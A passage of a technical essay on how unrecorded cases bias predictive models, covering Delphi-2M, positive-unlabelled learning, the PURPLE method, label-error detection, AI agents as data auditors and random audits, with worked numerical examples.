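For people with the same history and a constant rate, the average penalty is smallest when λ equals the number of recorded events divided by the number of days. Each day without a recorded diagnosis lowers the estimated rate, whether the person was well or saw no doctor. The model therefore learns a group's true rate times c, as the simpler predictors do. Shmatko and colleagues also insert artificial "no event" entries into each history, about one every five years, so that the model can update its predictions during long gaps.

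Delphi-2M's predictions reflected the way its training data were collected. UK Biobank didn't have every source of records for every participant. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, the predicted rates were on average ten times as high for people with some other hospital record as for people without one. For septicaemia, a dangerous blood infection diagnosed in hospital in 93% of cases, the predicted rate was eight times as high.

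Part of the tenfold difference must be real, because sick people end up in hospital. Shmatko and colleagues acknowledge this, but conclude that some of the associations are artefacts of incomplete records. In this case researchers have examined how missing records affect a trained model's predictions, but nobody knows how much of the difference the missing records caused.

The Delphi-2M study measured this gap by source of data, not by how completely each social group's illnesses were recorded. The model reproduces the lower disease rates recorded among White participants and the higher rates recorded in deprived areas, even though ethnicity and deprivation weren't among its inputs. It must have picked up these patterns from related information, such as earlier diagnoses, smoking and weight. If people in deprived areas also have more undiagnosed illness, the true difference is larger than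 the one the model learned, but the study has no separate count of illness to check this against.

Accuracy tests can't settle the question either. The predicted rates closely matched case counts in held-out UK Biobank records, but those records have the same gaps. Shmatko and colleagues also tested the model, without retraining, on 1.93 million people in Danish registries. The average AUC was 0.67, against 0.69 in a similar test on UK Biobank. Denmark collects its records differently, so the small drop suggests that most of what the model learned isn't specific to British data. But Danish registries also contain only diagnosed illnesses, so a model could pass this test while ranking people with undiagnosed illness too low in both countries.

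The gaps could also spread to models that are not trained on the original records. Shmatko and colleagues used Delphi-2M to generate artificial medical histories and trained a new model on them alone. Its average AUC was 0.74, about three percentage points below the original's. Artificial histories may protect patients' privacy, but a generator that has learned low rates for people with missing hospital records will presumably produce histories with too few hospital diagnoses for similar people. The new model would then treat those histories as complete.

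## Where the comparison with surveillance and with ordinary classification fails

Missing diagnoses distort Delphi-2M in much the same way as they distort a county's disease count. Other kinds of training data fit this comparison less well. Epidemiologists know how many people live in a county and have written rules for what counts as a case, while a company training on user flags may have neither a known population nor a written definition. Most research on wrong labels deals with errors in both directions and assumes that somebody has correct labels to test on.

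### Errors in both directions

Let p be a person's true risk. If a share a of healthy people appear in the record as cases, and a share b of ill people appear as healthy, then

p(s = 1 | x) = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p)

Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, start from this formula. The usual textbook error has a = b = r, as if a clerk pressed the wrong key now and then. In that case

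p(s = 1 | x) = r + (1 − 2r)p

Subtracting one half from the right side leaves (1 − 2r)(p − ½). If r is below one half, this is positive exactly when p is above one half, so a cut-off of 0.5 still gives the ideal decision. When the only errors are missed cases, a = 0 and b = 1 − c, and the formula reduces to c × p, which exceeds one half only if p is above 1/(2c).

| True risk | Learned risk, 30% of labels flipped | Learned risk, c = 0.8 | Learned risk, c = 0.4 |
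|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

With c at 0.8, the decision changes only for people whose true risk is between 0.5 and 0.625. With c at 0.4, the threshold is 1.25. No risk can exceed 1, so the clinic in the earlier example would treat no one in group B. Yet if 10% of the group are ill, only 6% of its labels are wrong, compared with 30% in the second column.

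Random flips also leave the ranking of whole classifiers intact. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the standard proof, which shows that a classifier's expected error rate on the flipped labels is r + (1 − 2r) times its true error rate. A better classifier therefore still looks better. A similar calculation for missed cases gives

apparent errors = (1 − c) × ill people + healthy people flagged + (2c − 1) × ill people not flagged

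The first term is the same for every classifier. If c is below one half, the last term is negative, and missing an ill person makes the classifier look more accurate. As an example, consider two classifiers applied to 1,000 people, 200 of whom are ill. One flags 160 of the ill and 40 of the healthy, and the other flags nobody.

| | Useful classifier | Flags nobody |
|---|---|---|
| True errors | 80 | 200 |
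| Apparent errors, 30% of labels flipped | 332 | 380 |
| Apparent errors, c = 0.4 | 152 | 80 |

More data can make up for random flips. In the guarantee that Diochnos presents, the required sample size is proportional to 1/(1 − 2r)², so raising r from 0.1 to 0.4 multiplies it by 16. With c at 0.4, however, a larger sample only makes the learner more likely to flag nobody.

Random flips can do harm too. The result above holds only for a cut-off of 0.5. If r is 0.3, a clinic that treats everyone who scores above 0.3 would treat everyone with any risk. If r is 0.1 in group A and 0.4 in group B, someone in A with a true risk of 0.6 scores 0.58, while someone in B with a true risk of 0.8 scores only 0.56. Some learning methods also miss the ideal decision even when the flips leave it unchanged. Cannings and colleagues simulated data with one positive in ten and flipped 30% of the training labels.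 As the data grew, two common methods came close to the best possible error rate of 7.0%, but the error rate of linear discriminant analysis, which separates the classes with a straight boundary, stayed well above it.

Theorists study one-sided error, and Diochnos lists it as a special case. The model in that survey closest to group-dependent under-reporting divides examples into a few regions, each with its own error rate. Two groups and two true outcomes would make four regions. But the model usually requires every error rate to be below one half, and the rate is above that limit if 60% of a group's cases go unrecorded.

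The remedy is simple if someone knows c. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, explain that a builder can either divide the scores by c or lower the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.5c. They assume one c for everybody, whereas here each group needs its own. An epidemiologist also divides a county's count by c, so one-sided error makes this kind of training more like surveillance and less like textbook classification. A builder therefore can't rely on theorems about random flips.

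### Testing without correct labels

In the theory that Diochnos surveys, a learner trains on noisy examples but is judged by its error rate on correct ones. Experimenters do the same. Cannings and colleagues, for example, flipped labels only in the training data and kept a correctly labelled test set, which County B's builder does not have.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, found that many published methods for handling missing positives used known negatives to choose their settings, although users of those methods wouldn't have such labels. They propose two substitutes. The first compares the accuracy of different models, but the builder must know what share of people are truly positive. The second is AUC with every unrecorded person counted as a negative. They prove that a model with a higher expected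 score on the second measure also has a higher true AUC, provided that every true case has the same chance of being recorded.

That condition fails here. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and in each group half the people have a true risk of 0.5 and half have a true risk of 0.3. Let c be 0.8 in A and 0.4 in B. One model ranks everyone by true risk and another ranks them by recorded risk. The second model puts A's low-risk members (0.24) above B's high-risk members (0.20).

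| Model ranks people by | AUC on true outcomes | AUC on recorded labels |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Recorded risk | 0.55 | 0.65 |

A builder who trusts the recorded labels will choose the worse model. More generally, the 2013 paper *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* concludes that, except in special cases, the classifier that performs best on contaminated labels is not the one that performs best on true labels.

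A builder can still measure the share of true cases that a model finds in each group, as long as cases within that group go missing at random. Bekker and Davis point out that precision, the share of flagged people who are true cases, can't be measured this way.

Epidemiologists also lack a trustworthy test set, so this problem doesn't weaken the analogy with surveillance. The tuberculosis model for Brazil fitted the recorded counts very well, but that fit couldn't show whether its corrections were right.

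### Rates and individual decisions

A builder who only needs to rank people can sometimes manage with less information than an epidemiologist. A health department deciding how many nurses to hire needs to know how many people are ill, but a clinic with 50 places only needs to know who should come first, and the ratio between the groups' values of c is enough for that. The corrected scores fall in the same order whether c is 0.8 in A and 0.4 in B or 0.4 in A and 0.2 in B, although the corrected number of cases is twice as large in the second case.

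This difference depends more on the question than on the field. A clinic that treats everyone above a fixed risk needs to know the level of risk, while an epidemiologist who compares two counties needs only a ratio.

More importantly, a correct total can hide mistakes about individuals. Scaling County B's 250 recorded cases up to 1,000 gives the right total without identifying the other 750 people, and the count model does the same when it adds missing cases. A clinic, however, has to find those people. In the simulated Bogotá, dividing by the exact reporting rates gave most districts about the right number of hot spots but put the hot spots in the wrong places.

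This happens in the earlier example, where people who live alone had a true risk of 0.6 and a c of 0.3, while others in their group had a true risk of 0.3 and a c of 0.8. If the two kinds of people are equally common, the records capture 47% of the group's cases. Dividing everyone's score by 0.47 gives 0.39 for those who live alone and 0.51 for the others. The average is now correct, at 0.45, but those who live alone still score lower despite their higher true risk.

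The analogy still holds, but someone building a predictor needs a more detailed estimate of c than a health department does, because one figure per group may be enough to set a budget but useless for ranking people on a waiting list.

### Denominators and case definitions

Dividing a county's 250 recorded cases by its census population gives a rate, and the census usually breaks that population down by age, sex and ethnicity. Flags have several possible denominators, and the choice can reverse a comparison. Suppose two communities each write 100,000 posts. The first community's posts get a million views and 100 flags, and the second's get 200,000 views and 40 flags. The first community draws 2.5 times as many flags per post, but the second draws twice as many per view. People can only flag posts they have seen, so views look like the better denominator for studying who reports, but a builder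 with only a file of flagged posts has neither figure. A platform may also not know which group its readers and writers belong to, in which case it can't calculate a separate c for each group.

A platform can build a denominator from its own logs. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes how to sample content, label it with a language model and estimate how much of it breaks a rule. This replaces flags as an antibody survey replaces doctors' reports, and in both, false positives can inflate the estimate when the thing measured is rare. If 0.1% of content breaks the rule, a model that catches 90% of violations and wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless content will produce an estimate of 0.19%, nearly double the true rate. If 1% breaks the rule, the same model's estimate is almost exactly right. The paper adds that the usual correction goes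 wrong if the model makes more mistakes on widely seen content than on the sample used to check it.

Disease surveillance also has case definitions, such as a positive laboratory test or a set of symptoms. These leave some doubt. In the measles outbreak on the Utah–Arizona border, for example, one of the estimates rose under a looser definition. Still, everyone who applies a written definition is trying to count the same thing. Platforms have written rules too, but users flag whatever they object to, whether or not it breaks a rule.

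The missing denominator is therefore a practical problem for a platform, which can solve it by sampling. The problem is more serious for outside researchers, who can't draw the sample.

### Disputed labels

A person either had measles or didn't, even if nobody ever tested them, but whether a post is "toxic" or "helpful" depends on who judges it. Suppose users flag 40 of 1,000 posts. One panel of readers judges 100 of the posts toxic and another judges 200 toxic, and both panels include all 40 flagged ones. Then c, the share of toxic posts that were flagged, is 0.4 by the first panel's labels and 0.2 by the second's. A larger audit wouldn't resolve the difference, because the panels disagree about what toxic means. If they also disagreed about the flagged posts, even the direction of the error would be uncertain, since a flag that one panel accepts may be a false positive to the other.

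Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, applied one statistical method to both kinds of label: intimate partner violence in hospital records and toxicity in 400,000 comments from news sites. They cite an estimate that doctors diagnose only about 25% of true cases of intimate partner violence. They estimated that toxicity was most common in comments that referred to transgender, Black, Muslim or homosexual people, and they note that earlier research agrees. A missed case in the hospital data is a patient whose partner was violent and whose record doesn't mention it, whereas a missed case in the comments depends on whose idea of toxicity the reader accepts. The agreement with earlier research is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the earlier studies used a suitable standard.

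One option is to replace the disputed outcome with something countable, such as the share of a named panel of readers who would call the post toxic. Diochnos lists learning models of roughly this type, in which the target is a probability instead of a yes or no. Missing labels and c then have a clear meaning again, but only relative to that panel, which somebody has to choose. In the chatbot example, group A and group B liked different answers. Collecting every missing rating would have shown how many people preferred each answer, but not whose preference the chatbot should follow.

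Doctors also disagree about some labels, such as whether a patient died with COVID-19 or from it. But contested cases are usually a minority in medicine, while they may be a large part of toxicity data. This weakens the analogy with surveillance, and no correction for under-reporting can fix that.

### County patterns and the people in them

Much of the evidence on under-ascertainment compares places. Using it to correct scores for individuals risks the ecological fallacy of assuming that a pattern among areas also holds among the people who live in them. In the two counties below, group B makes up a larger share of the cases in County K, which also records a smaller share of its cases.

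| | Cases in A | Share recorded | Cases in B | Share recorded | Share recorded, whole county |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| County J | 600 | 50% | 400 | 65% | 56% |
| County K | 400 | 25% | 600 | 45% | 37% |

The records include 53% of B's cases and 40% of A's, but anyone who sees only the last column and the mix of groups will suspect that B's cases go missing more often. County K may have an understaffed health department that loses cases of every kind. A builder who raised B's scores to compensate would make the error worse. Extending a straight line through the two counties gives a c of 94% for a county with only A's cases and −1% for one with only B's. The impossible negative figure is a useful warning, but other data could easily give wrong figures that look plausible.

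The county totals also fit the opposite explanation. The last column would be the same if County J had recorded 66% of A's cases and 41% of B's, and County K had recorded 52% and 27%.

In a classic example using the 1930 US census, Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* showed that people born abroad were more likely to be illiterate than people born in the United States (9.9% against 3.1%), a correlation of +0.118. Across states, however, the correlation between the share of residents born abroad and the share who were illiterate was −0.526, probably because immigrants had settled in states where most other people could read. Grouping the states into nine larger regions moved the correlation even further from the individual-level value, to −0.619. Smaller areas can still give biased estimates. *Combining aggregate and individual-level data to estimate individual-level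 associations between air pollution* notes that the bias grows as differences among people within counties increase relative to differences between counties.

Uncounted COVID-19 deaths may be a milder case. Stokes and colleagues found a gap of nine percentage points between the counties with the largest and smallest Black shares of residents. Kiang and colleagues, using individual death certificates, estimated a gap of three points between Black and White adults. The studies used different methods and periods, so the contrast isn't proof, but it is consistent with some of the county gap reflecting differences between places rather than between racial groups.

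Researchers keep using area data because records linking each person's circumstances to their outcome are often unavailable, according to *Assessing and adjusting for bias in ecological analysis using multiple sample datasets*. County studies are still good evidence that c varies, but they are poor evidence for the value of c that a builder should apply to a particular person. The analogy doesn't carry over to that value.

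### Comparing similar people

County totals can't separate a difference in risk from a difference in recording. Training data can help because they have a row for each person, so a builder can compare people in groups A and B who have the same age, symptoms and medical history. If we assume that such people have the same risk in both groups, and 24% of those in A but 12% of those in B have a case on record, then a case in A is twice as likely to be recorded as a case in B.

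The comparison gives only the ratio of the two values of c, so it can't distinguish 0.8 and 0.4 from 0.4 and 0.2, but a ranking across groups needs only that ratio. Shanmugam and Pierson build their method on this kind of matching, which depends heavily on the features. If people in B are healthier than people in A with the same recorded symptoms, their better health will look like missing records.

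## What a training pipeline can detect from its own data

Comparing similar people from different groups reveals a reporting gap only if they have the same risk. Without that assumption, no calculation on the training data can distinguish a healthy group from one whose cases go unrecorded.

Suppose 2% of the people in group B are recorded as ill. Perhaps 2% were ill and the health department recorded them all, or 8% were ill and it recorded a quarter of them. The dataset below fits both possibilities. It has 10,000 people from each group and one feature, a symptom. The record for group A is complete.

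| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the symptom | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Of these, recorded as cases | 240 (24%) | 120 (6%) |
| People without the symptom | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| Of these, recorded as cases | 360 (4%) | 80 (1%) |
| All recorded cases | 600 (6%) | 200 (2%) |

If B's record is also complete, its 9,800 zeros are all healthy people. If it contains only a quarter of the cases, 600 of the 9,800 are ill, 360 with the symptom and 240 without. B's true risks are then 24% with the symptom and 4% without, the same as A's. The file is identical either way, so any program that reads it must give the same output.

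With enough data, a predictor will learn risks of 6% and 1% for B and will look calibrated on held-out labels, whether or not B's record is complete. Its AUC within B will be 0.70, and a rule that flags nobody in B will be 98% accurate on those labels. If B's record is incomplete, the rule's true accuracy is only 92%, but the builder can't calculate that from the file.

Counties E and F had the same problem with their counts, and giving each person a separate row doesn't solve it. Shanmugam and Pierson cite a proof that one can't determine how common a condition is from training data of this kind without further assumptions.

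If c is the same for everyone in B, it must be at least 6%, the highest recorded risk in the group, because no true risk can exceed 100%. The true prevalence could therefore be anywhere from 2% to 33%.

### Counting people and comparing accuracy

A common check is whether each group has enough rows. Both groups here have 10,000, and under-reporting doesn't change these counts, because people whose cases go unrecorded are still in the table.

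Ceccon and colleagues also found that the number of rows from the disadvantaged group had little effect on a predictor's fairness. They removed 20%, 80% and then all of the group's rows from the training data, but kept the group in the test set. The gap in true positive rate between groups grew significantly in only two of eight comparisons. For employment, it stayed at 0.05 throughout. For income, the gap between men and women was 0.08 with all the data, 0.09 with 80% of the women removed, and 0.21 with all of them removed. Relabelling all the high-earning women as low earners had raised it to 0.55.

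The likely reason is that a rule learned from one group also worked for the other. Missing rows should matter more where groups need different rules. Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that if a group's labels are even mildly wrong, leaving the group out of training may be better than including it. When 20% of the group's positives were mislabelled, leaving the group out reduced the gap in six of the eight comparisons, but by more than a standard deviation in only one.

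Another common check compares accuracy between groups. In the example, the AUC on recorded labels is 0.66 within A and 0.70 within B, so the predictor seems to work better for the group that may be missing three-quarters of its cases. Missing cases do lower AUC, but only slightly when the outcome is rare. If cases go missing at random within a group,

AUC on recorded labels = (1 − m) × true AUC + m × 0.5

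where m is the share of recorded negatives who are really ill. In B, m would be 600/9,800, or about 6%, which lowers the AUC from 0.72 to 0.70. An illness that is harder to predict could easily have a larger effect.

Ceccon and colleagues propose a more sensitive measure, the "separation difference", which is intended to detect wrong labels. It is part of their Data Bias Profile, a short numerical summary of a dataset that also records the difference in group sizes and how well the features predict the group. The separation difference averages the two gaps that Chang and colleagues measured, one in AUC within each group and the other in ranking across groups. In the example, a recorded case from A outranks a recorded negative from B 88% of the time, a recorded case from B outranks a recorded negative from A 55% of the time, and the separation difference is 0.14.

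When Ceccon and colleagues relabelled more of one group's positives as negatives, the measure rose in nearly every dataset, even though the held-out labels had the same errors. They could compare each result with its value before the relabelling, but a builder has only one value, and it would be 0.14 whether B's cases are missing or B is healthier. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell biased data from a real difference between groups, and they give no threshold for concern. The profile is still a reasonable way to choose which datasets to investigate.

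### Looking for individual wrong labels

Confident learning, a popular way to find labelling errors, scores each row with a model trained on other rows. Each label's threshold is the average probability the model predicts for that label among the rows that carry it. A row is suspect if its predicted probability for the opposite label exceeds the opposite label's threshold.

In the example, the average predicted risk among the 800 recorded cases is 10%, which the method uses as the threshold for a suspected missed case. People in A who have the symptom have a predicted risk of 24%, so the method flags the 760 of them with no recorded case, all of whom are healthy. Nobody in B has a predicted risk above 6%, so the method finds no missed cases there, even if there are 600. It also flags B's 80 recorded cases without the symptom as probable mistakes. More informative features would help, but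 the method would still flag suspected missed cases mainly in the group with better records.

The method works better when the true answer is visible in the data. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* applied it to 30,000 photographs of faces with hand-drawn outlines, shrinking the outlines for some of the women and none of the men. The audit's suspected error rate stayed around 3% for men. For women, it rose from 3.1% with no outlines altered to 9.3% with a quarter altered and 15.0% with half altered. The audit also identified that the outlines were too small rather than too large.

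Ordinary accuracy scores were misleading in the same experiment. As the share of altered outlines rose from half to three-quarters, the gap between men and women fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points when measured against the altered outlines, but grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points when measured against the originals.

The audit succeeded because a face has a visible edge and many of the women's outlines were still correct, so the model could learn where the edge was. When the researchers shrank all the women's outlines, the model partly learned the wrong edge and the signal weakened. Health records are usually harder to audit, because symptoms rarely show for certain whether someone is ill. If only a quarter of the ill people with a given set of features have a recorded case, a well-fitted model will give a new person with those features at least a 75% probability of having no recorded case.

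The audit also can't explain every difference it finds. In unaltered skin photographs, the suspected error rate was 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin. The outlines may have been worse in the darker-skin images, or the edges may have been harder to see. According to the paper, its measures indicate possible label bias and don't directly estimate true error.

Influence functions trace a model's mistakes back to the training rows that contributed to them. The influence of row j on the prediction for test person k is approximately

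−∇L_k · H⁻¹ ∇L_j

Here L is the model's loss on one example, ∇L is how that loss changes with the model's parameters, and H measures the curvature of the average training loss. A positive value means giving row j more weight would worsen the prediction for person k, which may be a sign that row j is mislabeled.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics* (2023), Adebayo, Hall and colleagues adapted this idea to find labels that harm calibration for a particular group. They flipped 10% to 30% of training labels at random and checked how many of the 50 highest-ranked rows were wrong. Their ranking did 10% to 40% better than the alternatives. Ranking rows by training loss worked poorly, probably because models can memorise wrong labels. But the flips were equally common in every group, so the study didn't test whether the method can find a reporting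 gap.

In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) relabelled 20% of handwritten nines as fours. A cut-off on the influence score flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones. They then introduced one-sided error into chest X-ray data by changing 20% of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs to negative. The wrong labels still tended to have higher scores, but their scores overlapped much more with those of the correct labels. For one misclassified X-ray shown in the paper, three of the ten most harmful training images were mislabelled, whereas picking ten at random would have found at most two on average.

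Both studies start from mistakes on a test set whose labels the researchers treat as correct. On County B's test set, a predictor that correctly flags an unrecorded case appears to be mistaken. The rows that contributed most to this "mistake" would tend to be correctly recorded cases of similar people, so a builder who removed or relabelled them would make the record less complete. A builder can avoid this by using a small set of checked labels. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) needed only about 50 to detect labellers' bias towards long answers.

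### Estimating how many cases are missing

Positive-unlabelled learning seems suited to incomplete records because it doesn't treat blanks as negatives, but its methods usually have to assume that some people are certain to be positive in order to estimate how many positives are missing. If that assumption holds and every true case in the group has the same chance, c, of being recorded, the highest recorded risk in the group equals c.

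In the example, this means assuming that everyone with the symptom is ill. The estimates of c are then 6% in B and 24% in A, which give estimated prevalences of 33% in B and 25% in A. Both prevalences are far too high, because only 24% of people with the symptom are ill even where records are complete. Shanmugam and Pierson consider this kind of assumption unrealistic in medicine, where a set of symptoms seldom makes a diagnosis certain.

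Wang and colleagues compared 17 positive-unlabelled methods on two sets of images and two smaller datasets. No method was best throughout, and some early, simple ones did well. Part of the difference in performance came from how the unlabelled rows were drawn. Many methods are designed for unlabelled rows that are a random sample of the whole population. In a health record, the recorded cases are taken out of that population, so illness is rarer among the people left. If 800 of B's 10,000 members are ill and 200 of those cases are recorded, the illness rate is 8% in the whole group but 6.1% among those without a recorded case. Wang and colleagues corrected for this by adding the recorded positives back to the unlabelled rows during training. In one image task, this raised an early method's accuracy from 80% to 86%.

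They also confirmed that a good ranking doesn't guarantee a usable cut-off. When they chose settings by maximising AUC with unlabelled images treated as negatives, one method had a true AUC of 0.93 but an accuracy of 50%, evidently because it labelled every image positive.

The comparison is useful for choosing a method when all positives are equally likely to be recorded, as they were in its data. It gives no evidence of how the 17 methods would perform if one group's cases were recorded less often.

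### What the same-risk assumption adds

The two prevalences above, 33% and 25%, are both wrong, but their ratio of 1.33 is correct if A's record is complete and B's is a quarter complete. The true prevalences are then 8% and 6%, so the same mistake inflated both figures by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. Shanmugam and Pierson's method, PURPLE, relies on this cancellation and estimates only ratios.

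It relies on the same-risk assumption and on the two behind the earlier formula for learned risk: no false positives, and a single c for each group. Then

p(s = 1 | x, g) = p(y = 1 | x) × c_g

Dividing this equation for B by the same equation for A removes the true risk and leaves c_B/c_A. In the example, that ratio is 6%/24% for people with the symptom and 1%/4% for people without it, both of which equal one quarter.

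The levels remain unknown, but the method can estimate a quantity r(x) that is proportional to true risk. A group's prevalence is the average risk of its members, and the unknown multiplier cancels when one prevalence is divided by another:

prevalence in B / prevalence in A = Σ p(x | B) r(x) / Σ p(x | A) r(x)

With r set at 24 for people with the symptom and 4 for people without it, this gives

(0.2 × 24 + 0.8 × 4) / (0.1 × 24 + 0.9 × 4) = 8/6 = 1.33

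Setting r at 48 and 8 gives 16/12, the same answer. The record shows three times as much illness in A as in B, but the method estimates a third more illness in B than in A. This reversal comes entirely from the assumption that B's low recorded risk at equal features reflects missing cases, not from any new data.

In practice, there are thousands of features, so Shanmugam and Pierson fit a simple neural network for r(x), with one extra parameter for each group's c, and train it to predict the recorded labels.

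The researchers tested PURPLE on records of about 450,000 visits to a Boston hospital, using invented diseases whose true cases they knew. The chance of having a disease rose with the number of "suspicious" diagnoses on a patient's record, in the same way for Black and White patients. They tried four sets of suspicious diagnoses, including ones that tend to accompany endometriosis and injuries associated with partner violence. They also varied how many cases went unrecorded in each group. PURPLE's estimates stayed close to the true ratio of disease rates between the groups, while some estimates from older methods were more than four times too high.

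These simulations show that the method can handle thousands of features. The simulated data met all three assumptions by design, so the results can't show how often data from real hospitals meets them.

### Partner violence and toxic comments

Shanmugam and Pierson then applied the method to 124,239 hospital stays by women admitted through the emergency department. The recorded label was a diagnosis code for abuse, and the features were the other codes from the same visit. They estimated that partner violence was about twice as common among women listed as legally unmarried as among other women, and more common among women on Medicaid than among those on Medicare, which mainly covers older people. Earlier research found differences in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring but doesn't confirm their size.

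The assumption that all cases within a group are equally likely to be recorded is doubtful here. A doctor is probably more likely to record abuse when a patient has facial injuries than when she has chronic pain. Suppose that in both groups in the example, ill people with the symptom are twice as likely to be recorded as ill people without it. Then the ratio of the true risks with and without the symptom is 12 to 4 instead of 24 to 4, and B has 1.17 times as much illness as A, but PURPLE would still estimate 1.33.

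The features may also be incomplete. If doctors spend less time with some patients, they may record fewer injuries as well as less abuse, and those patients would look healthier than they are.

Among comments that most readers hadn't labelled toxic, Shanmugam and Pierson looked for those the model scored as likely to be toxic. The 10% with the highest scores had been called toxic by a larger share of readers than the rest, so the model can find comments worth a second look. But an ordinary predictor trained on the same labels might do this equally well, because randomly missing labels don't change the ranking within a group. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the comparisons between groups are right.

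### Two checks, and what they miss

Shanmugam and Pierson suggest two ways to detect a broken assumption. One is to compare PURPLE with a model that lets each feature's effect differ between groups. If that model predicts held-out recorded labels better, at least one assumption is wrong. The other is to check calibration against the recorded labels within each group. The partner-violence model passed both checks.

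In the example, suppose B's recorded risk had been 6% with the symptom and 2% without it. The ratios of B's recorded risk to A's would then be one quarter and one half, so no single value of c_B/c_A would fit both, and with enough data both checks would fail. The builder would know that something was wrong, but not whether the groups differed in true risk or recording varied with the symptom.

With the original figures, both checks pass even if B's record is complete and its people are healthier, because a risk that is lower by the same factor for everyone in B produces the same recorded data as a lower c. Shanmugam and Pierson acknowledge that no check on the recorded data can rule out every such error. Passing is therefore only weak evidence for using the method, although failing a check is good evidence against it.

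They argue that PURPLE remains useful if the group with more illness also has a higher risk at equal features, because it then underestimates the disparity. For example, if B's risk were 1.5 times A's at equal features and B's prevalence were twice A's, PURPLE would estimate a prevalence ratio of 1.33 instead of 2. Their simulations also showed such underestimates.

The example shows that PURPLE can misidentify which group has more illness even under this condition, although they also conclude that it cannot. If both records are complete, A has three times B's prevalence and four times B's risk at equal features, so the condition holds. PURPLE nevertheless estimates A's prevalence at 0.75 times B's. That is below the true ratio of 3, as a lower bound should be, but it wrongly implies that B has more illness. The lower bound is therefore useful only to someone who already has good reason to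 think that a particular group has more illness.

### AI agents as data auditors

Developers increasingly let AI agents clean datasets and train models on them. No published test appears to check whether an agent notices that one group's cases are recorded less completely than another's. In the closest test, described in *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025), agents rate demographic bias in five datasets on a five-level scale. The correct ratings come from standard bias measures computed on the same data, so an agent could get full marks without considering whether any cases were missing.

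In *Exploring Agentic Approaches for Data Issue Detection and Repair in AI-Assisted Visualization* (2026), agents looked for simpler faults: inconsistent formats, missing values, duplicates and values out of range. Filling each blank with 0 removes the most obvious of these clues, the missing value, because an unrecorded case then looks like any other valid entry.

Agents can find a wrong label when it contradicts something they know. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), two sets of coding agents working on recordings of the Quran independently flagged the same training row without being asked to look for errors. The row's label had the wrong verse count for a chapter, and human reviewers confirmed the mistake. A missed diagnosis in County B's table is harder to find this way because it contradicts nothing else in its row.

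A selection problem is closer to a reporting gap. In *CausalGame* (2026), agents must choose a design that survives, using misleading samples of data. Their designs survived 63.8% of the time with biased samples and 72.5% with balanced ones. The bias hurt them, but the difference doesn't show how often they noticed it, because balanced data would make the task easier whether or not an agent could notice bias. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) found that language models drew confident but flawed conclusions from data with statistical traps, such as a third factor that drives both a supposed cause and its effect.

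Some agent behaviors in these tests could make a reporting gap worse. An agent in *AgentGym2* (2026) explored a dataset too little, misread its task and deleted all the null data. If one group's records have more blanks, this kind of deletion would remove more of that group's members. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) found agents less likely than experienced researchers to check an assumption against several sources. Newer models may do better in both respects.

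Even a perfect agent could not tell from the example file whether B's record was complete. It could notice that the zeros came from blanks, ask how cases reached the record, and refuse to report B's risk as 2% until it had an answer. A useful test would give agents a file like this one, with notes on how the health department collected it, and score them on whether they asked how cases reached the record.

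## What outside information adds: audits, known totals and duplicate reports

An AI agent that asks how group B's cases reached the record needs either someone who knows or a way to find out. The most direct way is to check people. Other methods cost less because they replace some of the checking with assumptions. They use facts already collected, such as who had a test, how common the disease is, or how many residents reported the same fallen tree.

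### Random audits

A random audit establishes the true outcome for people chosen by chance, including people with no recorded case. Suppose 2% of the people in each of groups A and B have a recorded case. The builder tests 1,000 people without one in each group and finds that 10 are ill in A and 40 in B. People without a recorded case make up 98% of each group, so

c in A = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 67%

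c in B = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.04) = 34%

The records made the groups look equally healthy, but about 3.0% of A and 5.9% of B are ill. Unlike PURPLE, the audit gives these figures without assuming that similar people have the same risk. It also avoids the main doubt about training on hospital deaths, because the audited people are chosen at random and should resemble the rest.

The estimates are rough because they rest on only 10 and 40 positives. The 95% intervals for c run from about 53% to 81% in A and from 27% to 42% in B. The builder can be confident that A's record is more complete, but the ratio between the two values of c could be from about 1.5 to 2.6.

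The precision of an audit's estimate depends on how many hidden cases it finds rather than how many people it checks. If it finds k cases, the typical error is about 1/√k of the estimate, or 32% for 10 cases and 16% for 40. If the disease were 100 times rarer, an audit of 1,000 people per group would find on average 0.1 hidden cases in A and 0.4 in B, and would most likely find none in either. To find 10 and 40 again, the builder would have to test 100,000 people in each group.

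Checking more people where cases are likely can reduce the number of checks needed. If the builder checks one in ten people with a symptom and one in a hundred of the others, each hidden case found counts as ten among people with the symptom and 100 among the others. But the builder can't skip people with low predicted risk, because a predictor trained on incomplete records gives low scores to the people whose cases go missing.

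As in antibody surveys, false positives can outnumber true ones when the outcome is rare, and people can refuse to take part. Suppose half of those invited in B decline, and hidden illness is twice as common among them as among participants. The true c in B is then 25%, not 34%.

An audit of this size also gives only one c per group, which can't correct the order of people within the group. The audited people are still useful for testing a predictor because their zeros are real, and County B's builder never had a sample like that.

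### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) already runs an audit of this kind, a research programme that examines a random sample of tax returns almost line by line. The IRS chooses most of the returns it audits because they show some sign of error, so those audits reveal little about the returns it leaves alone.

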